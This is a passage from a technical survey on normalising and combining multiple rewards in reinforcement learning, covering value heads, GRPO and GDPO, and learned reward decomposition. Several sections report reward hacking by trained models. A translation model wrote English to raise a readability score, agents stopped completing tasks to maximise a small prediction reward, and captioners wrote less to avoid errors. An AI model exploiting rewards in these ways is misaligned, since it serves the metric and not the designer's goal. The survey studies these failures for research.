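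Fatemi and Tavakoli also warn that a small error in a heavily weighted component can overshadow the others. In one of their designs, the component for rewards between 10 and 100 learns from those rewards divided by 100, and its value is multiplied by 100 when the agent chooses an action. This scaling helps the network learn, but it also magnifies errors in the value at action choice. An error of 0.02 in that head becomes 2 points, twice the largest single reward in the component for rewards up to 1.

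A categorical value loss turns the prediction into a classification. The head gives a probability $p_k$ to each of a fixed set of values $z_k$, and its prediction is $\sum_k p_k z_k$. The target is also a set of probabilities, $q_k$, which may be split between the two values nearest to the return. The loss and its gradient at the output $x_k$, before the outputs become probabilities, are

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = p_k - q_k.$$

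This gradient always lies between −1 and 1, however large the return is, but heads that share one set of values can still be out of balance. Suppose the values run from 0 to 2,000 in steps of 10, and predictions, like targets, are split between the two nearest values. A head that predicts 1,100 instead of 1,000 puts all its probability on the wrong value and gets gradients of size 1. A head that predicts 1.1 instead of 1 misplaces only 0.01 of its probability, so its gradients are 100 times smaller. That gap is narrower than the 1,000-fold difference between the two errors, but each head still needs a set of values, or a normalised target, that suits its own range.

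### Whether recent networks still suffer

Many recent algorithms already include some of these protections. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) trained agents on many versions of a reward at once. The agent explored using its normal reward, but the algorithm recalculated the reward with different weights in about half of the training updates. The network received those weights, or a learned code for them, as an extra input. In the main experiments, the new weights were between a quarter and four times the original ones.

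On 23 simulated control tasks, this improved performance on the normal reward by about 10%. Nauman and colleagues saw no more instability than with the original algorithm, and note that most of the rewards stayed "within a controlled range" around the normal one. If one version multiplied every weight by 4 and another by a quarter, returns under the same policy would differ by a factor of 16 and squared losses by a factor of 256, a much milder mismatch than the millionfold one in the earlier example.

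The underlying algorithm, SimbaV2 from 2025, also normalises rewards and uses a categorical loss, and Nauman and colleagues kept separate normalisation statistics for each version of the reward. They also tested an older algorithm, DrQ-v2, with a squared-error critic and no normalisation. Its final performance on nine image-based tasks also improved by about 10%, so moderate differences in scale are not always harmful, even without normalisation or a categorical loss.

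Network size may matter as well, since the extra rewards gave no benefit with SimbaV2 when the network was a quarter of the standard width. Nauman and colleagues also tried a separate head for each reward, using rewards from related tasks, and this worked about as well as giving the network the reward's identity as an input. But each head predicted the value of a complete reward, and the agent never added the predictions together, so the experiment doesn't test whether large components outweigh small ones when the agent chooses actions.

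*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), relies on categorical losses alone, without normalising rewards. One network with 16 million parameters learned up to 14 simulated humanoid tasks, predicting both rewards and values by classification. It outperformed earlier methods overall, including a 2025 method with about a billion parameters. A network can therefore learn from differently scaled rewards without normalising them. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare the categorical loss with a squared error, and their method also learns a model of the robot's physics and stores each task's experience separately. Removing the separate storage hurt performance more than any other change they tested.

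Target normalisation also appears in work on language agents. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to write a program that guides another through a task. The two models share the task reward but differ in output length and in their penalties for drifting from their starting behaviour, so their returns can differ in scale. Each model has its own critic, which normalises its targets with its own running mean and standard deviation, as in Pop-Art. Adding this normalisation raised success on a set of household tasks from 88.5% to 91.5%. The critics are separate networks, so the gain can't come from balancing a shared trunk. The paper reports only one success rate for each version, without a spread.

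These results suggest that current methods can handle moderate mismatches, but they don't show whether a modern network without separate scaling for each head could learn from reward components that differ in scale by a factor of a thousand. Testing that would require repeating Schaul and colleagues' comparison on a modern network, with conflicting component rewards and actions chosen using a composite value.

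### What normalisation gives up

Reward clipping is the simplest way to control scale, but it changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 10, yet both count as 1 after clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained with clipped rewards didn't value ghosts more than pellets, while one trained with Pop-Art and the true rewards learned to hunt ghosts. Clipping still produced the highest average score in Schaul and colleagues' single-head comparison, probably because collecting rewards often is a good strategy in many Atari games.

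Normalising advantages before adding them changes the task less visibly. As in the multi-critic robot methods, dividing component i's advantage by its spread $\sigma_i$ changes its weight from $w_i$ to $w_i/\sigma_i$. This effective weight can drift during training, even though the designer's chosen weights stay the same. Suppose the lander loses 100 points for a crash and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the crash return, ignoring discounting. When half of all attempts end in a crash, the standard deviation is 50. When only 1% do, it is about 10, so crashes count five times as much relative to fuel as they did at the 50% crash rate. At a crash rate of 0.01%, they count fifty times as much as at 50%. Normalising language-model rewards within a group of responses can shift the weights in a similar way.

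Hessel and colleagues wanted Atari games to have equal influence because nobody had decided how many points in one game should be worth a point in another. In Lunar Lander, however, the designer chose the relative sizes of the reward components, making the penalty for a crash as large as the penalty for 333 frames of main-engine burn. Dividing each component by its own spread discards that choice.

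Normalising only the training targets avoids this if the algorithm restores each value to its original scale before applying the weights. The agent would then make the same choices as before if its predictions were exact, but when they are imperfect, normalisation affects which errors the network reduces first. In the example with returns of 1,000 and 1, halving the large head's error reduces the error in the composite value by 50 points, while eliminating the small head's error reduces it by 0.1. A designer who cares only about the total might therefore prefer the unbalanced loss. In Schaul and colleagues' experiment, however, balancing the losses made even the large heads more accurate, so this trade-off didn't appear.

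## Normalising several rewards in language-model training

GRPO has no value heads, because it scores each of a language model's responses against others to the same prompt. The component rewards measure things such as whether an answer is correct, follows the required format and is short enough. Experiments with GRPO can therefore show how to combine rewards, but not whether separate heads learn well. The scale problem described for value losses also occurs in GRPO, but in a different form, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores.

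### What the summed score loses

If response j earns a total reward of $R_j$, its advantage in GRPO is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the responses to the same prompt.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives a small example of how normalising the total reward can lose information. A model writes two responses, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, as do totals of 1 and 2. Training therefore pushes the model no more strongly towards a response that is better on both rewards than towards one that is better on only one.

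A group of two responses is an extreme case, since normalising two numbers preserves only which is larger, even with a single reward. In bigger groups, GRPO keeps the relative spacing of the totals but still discards the size of the spread, and summing the rewards loses the information about which ones each response earned.

The paper's alternative, GDPO, uses decoupled normalisation. It rescales each reward i separately and then adds the results with weights $w_i$:

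$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}, \qquad S_j = \sum_i w_i A_{i,j}.$$

It then normalises these sums over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts:

$$\hat A_j = \frac{S_j - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The batch step stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. The table shows the size of the advantages in the example. The advantage is negative for the worse response and positive for the better one.

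| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO before the batch step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.707 | 1 | 1.414 |

Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also solves the problem in this example. Liu and colleagues therefore count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce in larger groups, and GDPO produces far more than GRPO with or without the division. But more distinctions aren't always better, because if the designer wants the highest total, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages.

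Suppose four responses earn (1, 0, 0, 0) for correctness and (0, 1, 1, 0) for format. The first three all have a total of 1, and GRPO treats them alike. GDPO gives them 0.63, 0.37 and 0.37, because it values the rarer reward more highly. In general, if a share p of the responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the normalised gap between earning it and missing it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

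Rewards that are rarely earned or rarely missed therefore count for more, as the lander's crash penalty did when crashes became rare. In a group of 16 answers where half are correct and one is too long, length counts about twice as much as correctness, even though the designer weighted them equally.

Liu and colleagues also give an example with three responses, in which the rewards are $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$. All the totals are 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. That is true of each reward, but not of the sum:

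| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised $r_1$ | 0.577 | 0.577 | −1.155 |
| Normalised $r_2$ | −0.577 | −0.577 | 1.155 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The batch step doesn't change this, because each normalised reward averages zero within every group, so the batch mean is also zero and a sum of zero stays zero. Unequal weights would produce a preference, but they would also do so in GRPO. GDPO changes how much each reward counts but is still a form of scalarisation. Normalising rewards separately can't determine which one the designer prefers when one rises exactly as the other falls.

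### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly, compared with 76.3%. GDPO's advantage was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

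GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy on the smaller model but scored 0% on format. This may be because the range of correctness scores is six times as wide as the range of format scores. When all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, ordinary GRPO magnifies the remaining differences in format. Without the division, those differences stay small compared with the differences in correctness among responses to other prompts.

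The mathematics experiment gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The results below are for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Result | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
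| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter but reduced accuracy, and GDPO reduced it less. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four.

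The smallest model earned almost the full reward for length within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, but after about 400 steps it began to decline under GRPO, and the longest responses grew sharply. Under GDPO, correctness kept improving and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's decline to inaccurate advantages, but reweighting could also explain part of the difference. Once nearly every answer is short enough, GDPO penalises the rare overlong one much more heavily, which would limit the longest responses. Testing GRPO with a larger length weight would help separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues tried only smaller weights. They also don't report how much the mathematics results vary across training runs, so it is hard to tell how often the decline would occur.

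For code, the rewards were the share of tests passed, a length reward and, in some runs, a reward for code that runs without errors. With only the first two rewards, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points, and left the share of overlong responses about the same. With all three, pass rates were almost the same, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on every benchmark. On CodeContests, for example, overlong responses fell from 19.3% to 15.8% and bugs from 3.9% to 2.5%.

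### When the easy reward wins

Liu and colleagues tried to prioritise correctness over length in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on the length reward. Cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that when one reward is much easier than another, a model tends to maximise the easier one first, almost regardless of its weight.

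GRPO's normalisation partly explains its insensitivity to the length reward's weight. When the responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong, only length varies within the group. Multiplying the length reward by 0.5 then halves both the reward differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising each reward and was about as insensitive.

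The remedy is to give the easy reward only when the response also earns the hard one. With the original rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both total 1, so the total reward does not favour the correct answer. With the conditional reward, a wrong answer gets 0 at any length, a long correct answer gets 1 and a short correct answer gets 2. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME.

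| Length reward | Method | Correct | Too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward improved accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, more than switching from GRPO to GDPO did with the original reward. With GDPO, it also beat the untrained model's 55.4%. Lowering the weight on the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight worked as a designer would expect.

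The Apple paper *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) used a similar condition to train models that describe images. The models received rewards for making correct statements, covering what a reference description covers, and writing well. Because a model can avoid mistakes by writing very little, it received the writing reward only when the length of its description was within set limits. With an upper limit of three times the reference length and no lower limit, descriptions became very short. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length made them almost four times as long and raised a score for correctness and completeness from 39.4 to 54.0.

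### How a tiny reward becomes a large one

Suppose the second reward in the three-response example were worth only 0.01. The totals would be 1, 1 and 0.01, and GRPO would strongly favour the first two responses. GDPO would still rescale the second reward to −0.577, −0.577 and 1.155, and with equal weights these values would completely cancel the correctness reward. As in the multi-critic robot method, changing the size of the reward has no effect, but lowering its weight in GDPO does.

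GRPO stretches a tiny reward in the same way when nothing else varies in the group. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, published in July 2026, shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps and earned 10 points for completing the task. Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation, equal to a coefficient λ times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step:

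$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}).$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy, between 0 and 1. Over an attempt, these rewards add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which can't exceed $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they total at most 1% of the reward for success, so adding them looks harmless.

In every ALFWorld run that kept this reward under GRPO's usual normalisation, the agent ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises doesn't retreat to a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

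The cause lies in groups where every attempt fails. If s is an attempt's accumulated change in accuracy and nothing else varies, its advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient λ cancels during normalisation. Wang confirmed this by training with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend, and the success rate ended at 0% or 1% each time. With a small enough λ, the cancellation would no longer hold, because the agents also lost 0.1 points for invalid actions and that penalty would dominate the spread.

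Advantages of that size are possible because this implementation treats every step, rather than every attempt, as a separate sample. The largest possible normalised score among n values is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is only 1.5 for a group of four attempts. Four attempts of 50 steps, however, form a pool of up to 200 rewards, which raises the limit to about 14. The pooling also explains why the bound on the total reward offers no protection. The algorithm divides by the spread of the step rewards and never normalises their total, and the step rewards can keep rising and falling even when they add up to almost nothing.

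The failure then feeds itself. As the agent moves towards predictable situations, it completes fewer tasks, so more groups contain only failures and the prediction reward controls more of the updates. Wang tried several changes with the 4-billion-parameter model and tested the final agents on 140 games:

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Usual GRPO | 42.9% |
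| Yes | Usual GRPO | 0.7% |
| Yes | GRPO, ignoring groups where all attempts fail | 40.7% |
| Yes | GRPO without the division | 52.9% |
| No | GRPO without the division | 57.9% |
| Yes | Decoupled, with a cap on the prediction reward | 27.9% |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse, which is strong evidence that the collapse required the division. Even then, the prediction reward didn't help, since the agent without it did at least as well. Decoupled normalisation also prevented the collapse, but the agent did worse than the baseline, and a second run reached only 32.1%. In that version, the prediction reward was normalised separately and λ capped its contribution, so the cap probably limited the damage. Each rate is uncertain by about eight points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

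Reducing λ to zero avoided the collapse only when it was done early in training. An agent that had already collapsed did not recover when the division was removed. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success during training roughly halved, but the agent never became stuck. Permanent collapse therefore seems to require a reward that the agent can learn to exploit, although amplified noise is harmful by itself.

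The experiments use one family of models and one software framework, and Wang ran most variants only once. But the cancellation follows from simple algebra, and the same failure appeared in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The success rate was 1.0% with the prediction reward, 60.4% without it, and 59.4% with the reward but without the division.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes it a hundred times larger if everything else is equal.

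*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that a prompt's reward variance indicates how quickly its gradient changes as the policy changes. Large steps are riskier where the variance is high, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them smaller. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, the benefit was strongest in the middle of training, while noisy gradients could hide it early on. The argument does not apply to Wang's agents, because the variance in their failed groups came from the prediction reward and carried little information about the task.

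### What other teams found

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues proposed decoupled normalisation before GDPO, in *MO-GRPO* (September 2025), but without the batch step. They prove that, for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, whereas with decoupled normalisation both are 0.71.

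Their clearest example is translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to raise its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. Ichihara and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with the original model's. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model.

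| Model and target language | GRPO | GRPO without the division | MO-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

MO-GRPO won every comparison, including those with undivided advantages. The 88.8% is puzzling, though, because that model's accuracy score didn't change during training and its readability score rose by only 0.01. The judge must have responded to something the two rewards don't measure.

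Ichihara and colleagues also tested GRPO and MO-GRPO on a simple choice among 50 actions with three rewards. Each reward depended on the same underlying quality of the action, but with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 or 0.1. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest reward, while MO-GRPO found good actions faster. The reward with the smallest spread was the most informative in this test but a distraction in Wang's experiment, so an algorithm can't use a reward's variance to determine whether the reward is informative.

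Later studies compared GRPO with decoupled normalisation (GDPO) on new tasks. Ye and colleagues used GDPO for their three captioning rewards. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model that fills in many tokens at once, with rewards for accuracy and speed. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method for writing code with GDPO.

| Task | GRPO | Decoupled |
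| --- | --- | --- |
| Captions, correctness and completeness score | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Fast text generation, accuracy on school mathematics | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| Code, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Code, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Code, 3-billion-parameter model | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Code, 7-billion-parameter model | 47.3% | 48.9% |

The code results show almost no benefit from GDPO except on the largest model. They are the most useful independent check because the researchers were not promoting GDPO. The captioning gain is far larger. GRPO left the captioning model below the 43.3 it scored before training and made its captions shorter, which suggests that the model was avoiding mistakes by writing less. But neither the captioning nor the fast-generation comparison shows whether better reward weights would have fixed GRPO's results.

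In a smaller test, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) found in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that GDPO improved accuracy on questions about images by about 2% on average. They rely on ε to stabilise rewards that barely vary within a group, which works only if the spread is about as small as ε. In Wang's software ε was 0.000001, so a spread of 0.01 would be ten thousand times ε, too large for it to help.

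*LightningRL* takes the stronger precaution of discarding groups in which every response is wrong, because the speed reward then takes over and the model can learn to be fast and wrong. It also discards groups in which all responses are about equally fast. Without this filtering, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.2%.

CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the divisor. If $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group, the advantage is

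$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}.$$

Dividing every reward by the same number preserves the designer's relative weights. A tiny reward also stays tiny when it is the only one that varies, since the sum of correlations is then 1. On the four code models, CorrGRPO scored between 0.8 and 4.2 points higher than GRPO. But the divisor can come close to zero. In the three-response example with a second reward of 0.01, the two rewards have a correlation of −1, so the correlations add up to zero and only ε remains in the divisor. The advantages then become enormous unless the software guards against this.

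### When separate normalisation matches the joint objective

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, published in April 2026, offer a theorem on how much an agent loses by normalising rewards separately. They compare the policy that is best for GRPO's summed objective with the policy that is best for a weighted sum of separate GRPO objectives. For K rewards and groups of G responses, they bound the loss by

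$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2G}\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\,|\mathrm{Cov}(R_k,R_l)| + \frac{K-1}{G}\,\sigma_{\text{norm}}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{norm}}^2$ measures how far the separately normalised advantages differ from the joint one. According to this bound, separate normalisation is nearly harmless if the groups are large.

The proof doesn't establish this. It studies the difference

$$\Delta_j = A_j - \sum_k w_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma}\, A_{k,j},$$

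where σ is the standard deviation of the total and $\sigma_k$ that of reward k. Substituting $A_{k,j} = (r_{k,j} - \bar r_k)/\sigma_k$ cancels every $\sigma_k$ and leaves exactly $A_j$, so the difference is always zero. But the separate objective adds up $w_k A_{k,j}$ without the factor $\sigma_k/\sigma$. The proof bounds a quantity that is zero by definition and leaves out the one that matters.

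The real gap needn't shrink in large groups. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. Response A beats response B by 0.2 on the first reward and loses by 0.1 on the second, so A's summed reward is higher by 0.1. After separate normalisation, A leads by 0.4 on the first reward but trails by 1 on the second, so the algorithm favours B. Sampling more responses would only make the estimates of the two standard deviations more accurate.

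The supporting experiments don't settle the matter either. Adams and colleagues report that the loss falls as the rewards become more aligned, defining alignment as the sum of the weighted covariances between pairs of rewards, divided by the variance of the total. That variance contains each covariance twice, plus the variances of the separate rewards, so alignment must be below 0.5, but the paper reports values as high as 0.9. The paper's theoretical bound also falls steadily as alignment rises from 0 to 0.9, although according to its formula the bound should increase with the size of the covariance.

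The same paper proves that GRPO with several rewards converges, but it assumes that the gradient estimates are correct on average. *SeeUPO* (2026) disputes this kind of assumption, citing earlier work showing that dividing by the standard deviation biases GRPO's advantages. It also argues that, for a close relative of GRPO, this division removes the convergence guarantee unless the standard deviation is 1 for every prompt.

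Separate normalisation ranks the responses in a group exactly as the summed reward does if all the rewards have the same standard deviation within that group, because it then divides the whole weighted sum by one number. This holds however the rewards are correlated. When the standard deviations differ, separate normalisation changes the rewards' relative weights. This helps if the differences come from arbitrary units or noise, as in the translation and 50-action tests, but hurts if the designer made a reward small so that it would matter little.

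## Component collapse when the parts must be learned

Most of the designs described so far, including decoupled normalisation, need a list of component rewards. Some agents receive only the total reward and have to learn the components. The total doesn't show whether the learned components carry separate information, so one can collapse, by becoming constant or copying another, while the network still predicts the total perfectly.

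### Many splits fit the same total

If a network predicts two component rewards and is trained on the error in their sum, the first component can be any function of the state and action, as long as the second makes up the difference. The first could equal the whole reward and the second always be zero, or each could equal half the reward. Both splits fit the total exactly, but the second head gives no information beyond what a single prediction of the total would give.

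The loss and its gradients show why training doesn't choose between the splits:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R - \hat R_1 - \hat R_2\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat R_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat R_2} = -\big(R - \hat R_1 - \hat R_2\big).$$

The two gradients are always equal, so if a table stores the predictions, every update moves both by the same amount. For a reward of 2 and random starting predictions of 0.3 and −0.1, training ends at 1.2 and 0.8. The sum is right, but the difference of 0.4 comes entirely from the random start. A neural network won't preserve that difference exactly, because its predictions share weights, but its training provides no more information about which split is right.

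Heads with the same inputs and structure are also interchangeable. Swapping the weights of two heads leaves the sum and the loss unchanged, so a solution with four different components has 24 equally good orderings. A researcher who compares two training runs therefore has to work out which heads correspond. Two heads that start with identical weights receive identical updates, so they remain copies.

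### Rewards that an agent can obtain separately

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, choose between splits by looking at the behaviour each component would produce. Their network gives every component a share of the reward in each state. The shares are positive and add up to 1, so the components always add up to the total. A separate deep Q-network learns a policy $\pi_i$ for each component i. If $U_i^{\pi_j}$ is the value of component i under the policy that pursues component j, the network maximises

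$$J = \sum_i U_i^{\pi_i} - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j}.$$

The first sum is large when each policy can obtain its own component. The second subtracts whatever the policies collect of the other components along the way. Suppose a game has two goals worth 1 each, and the agent has time to reach only one. Ignoring discounting, the objective separates the splits as follows:

| Split | Own components | Other components | J |
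| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One goal each | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both goals to the first component | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Half of each goal to each component | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The range in the second row depends on how often the second policy reaches a goal by chance, since that policy has no reward to learn from.

Grimm and Singh tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid with a reward in each corner. In a successful run with four components, each component covered the reward in one corner. In another run, a single component covered all four corners, and in a third, one component covered three corners and another covered the fourth. The remaining components became trivial early in training and stayed that way. Grimm and Singh picked these runs to illustrate different outcomes, so the runs don't show how often each outcome occurs.

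A component gets stuck because only its own policy can restore its share of the reward. Giving component 2 a larger share of a reward raises J when $\pi_2$ reaches that reward, but lowers J when $\pi_1$ does. If component 2 loses almost all its reward before $\pi_2$ has learned to find any, its Q-network has almost nothing to learn from, so $\pi_2$ wanders. The algorithm estimates each value by following the policy for ten steps, and if $\pi_2$ reaches no reward in those steps, the gradient that could restore component 2 is zero. The other policies still reach rewards, so their gradients keep reducing component 2's share.

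To reduce collapse, Grimm and Singh gave more weight to the components with the lowest values. In their formula, if one component's own policy earns 1 and another's earns 0, their weights are about 1.2 and 8.8. They report that this made collapse much less common, but give no rate. The weights can keep a shrinking component from collapsing, but they can't restore one whose gradient is exactly zero.

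They also trained four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one with the highest J. If half of all runs collapsed, at least one of the four would still succeed 94% of the time. The published decompositions therefore show what the method can find without establishing the usual result of a single run.

On three Atari games, individual rewards were rarely split between the learned components. Grimm and Singh measured this with a score that is 0 when the components share a reward equally and 1 when one component receives all of it. The average scores were between 0.94 and 0.995. But the score would also be 1 if the same component received every reward in the game, so it can't detect that kind of collapse.

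The components mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen, rather than to the kinds of events a designer might have separated. J measures only whether a policy can collect one component without the others, which is easier when their rewards are far apart. Comparing the policies also requires restarting the game from chosen states, which many environments don't allow.

### Splitting the distribution of returns

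*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* avoids the restarts and learns the parts while training a single agent. Each head predicts a probability distribution over its component's return $Z_i$. The network combines two heads by convolution, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach each total:

$$P(Z_1 + Z_2 = v) = \sum_a P(Z_1 = a)\,P(Z_2 = v - a).$$

If two independent component returns are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, their total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The network trains on the distribution of the total, so training doesn't require the component rewards.

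The formula treats the component returns as independent, which the paper acknowledges is usually false. If the agent always earned exactly one of two rewards, the true total would always be 1, but the formula would still give the spread above. A version without this assumption performed worse in the paper's tests. MD3QN, described earlier, models the dependence directly, but Zhang and colleagues gave it the component rewards, so it did not have to learn them.

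Convolution rules out some useless splits. If each head held half of the same random return, the halves would be perfectly correlated, but convolution would treat them as independent and give only half the true variance. The method also limits each head's range. With two heads, each covers returns from −5 to 5 and the total covers −10 to 10. One head therefore can't represent a return of 8 alone, but it can still represent the whole return when that return is between −5 and 5.

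Two further features push the heads apart. The first, a disentanglement term, takes the action with the highest predicted value under each head and compares the distributions of total return predicted for those actions. The network's objective improves slightly when the distributions differ. Identical heads would always have the same highest-valued action, so the term would not improve the objective. The second feature gives each head its own number as an input, which the network turns into multipliers for the trunk's features, so the heads receive different versions of the same information. The researchers had first tried giving each head its own slice of the features, but this was not enough. The number makes it easier for the heads to differ but doesn't determine which reward belongs to which head.

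With either two or three heads, the method outperformed Rainbow, the strong deep Q-network it was built on, on six Atari games with three random seeds each. Three heads did better than two on some games, such as Seaquest, and about the same or slightly worse on others. Removing the disentanglement term, which encourages the heads to differ, lowered performance.

The evidence that the heads found the real parts of the reward comes mainly from Seaquest, where a submarine earns points by shooting sharks and rescuing divers, and has to surface for oxygen. The researchers estimated each component's reward as its current value minus γ times its value at the next step. One component dominated near the surface, and the other dominated when the submarine shot sharks. When the researchers let the shark-shooting head choose every action, the submarine attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen.

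This separation looks sensible, but the plotted rewards and action counts come from example trajectories. The results across three seeds measure how reliably the agent scores, but not whether each run finds the same components.

The training objective also doesn't make the split unique. Take any function Φ(s) of the state, subtract it from the first head's returns and add it to the second's:

$$Z_1' = Z_1 - \Phi(s), \qquad Z_2' = Z_2 + \Phi(s).$$

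The total is unchanged. Φ shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so each head's greedy action stays the same, and so does the disentanglement term. If the new returns fit within the heads' ranges, the objective is the same for both splits.

But the estimated component rewards can look very different. Suppose Φ is 1 when the submarine is deep and 0 at the surface, with γ = 0.99. The first component would appear to lose an extra point each time the submarine surfaced and gain an extra 0.99 each time it dived, with the opposite changes in the second. In a plot of these rewards, the first component would seem to concern depth, even though the agent's behaviour was the same.

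Stability could be tested directly by training several agents, running them on the same recorded states, matching their heads and measuring how closely the component rewards agree. Even close agreement would not prove the components correct. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites a study of reward-model ensembles in which the individual models often shared systematic errors.

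### Limiting what each component depends on

The successor method, *RD²* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020), chooses between ways of splitting the reward by the state features each component uses. It learns a mask for each component that selects features of the state, and predicts the component's reward from those features alone. The training loss has three parts, which make the predicted components add up to the total reward, keep the masks small, and make each mask include something that the others leave out.

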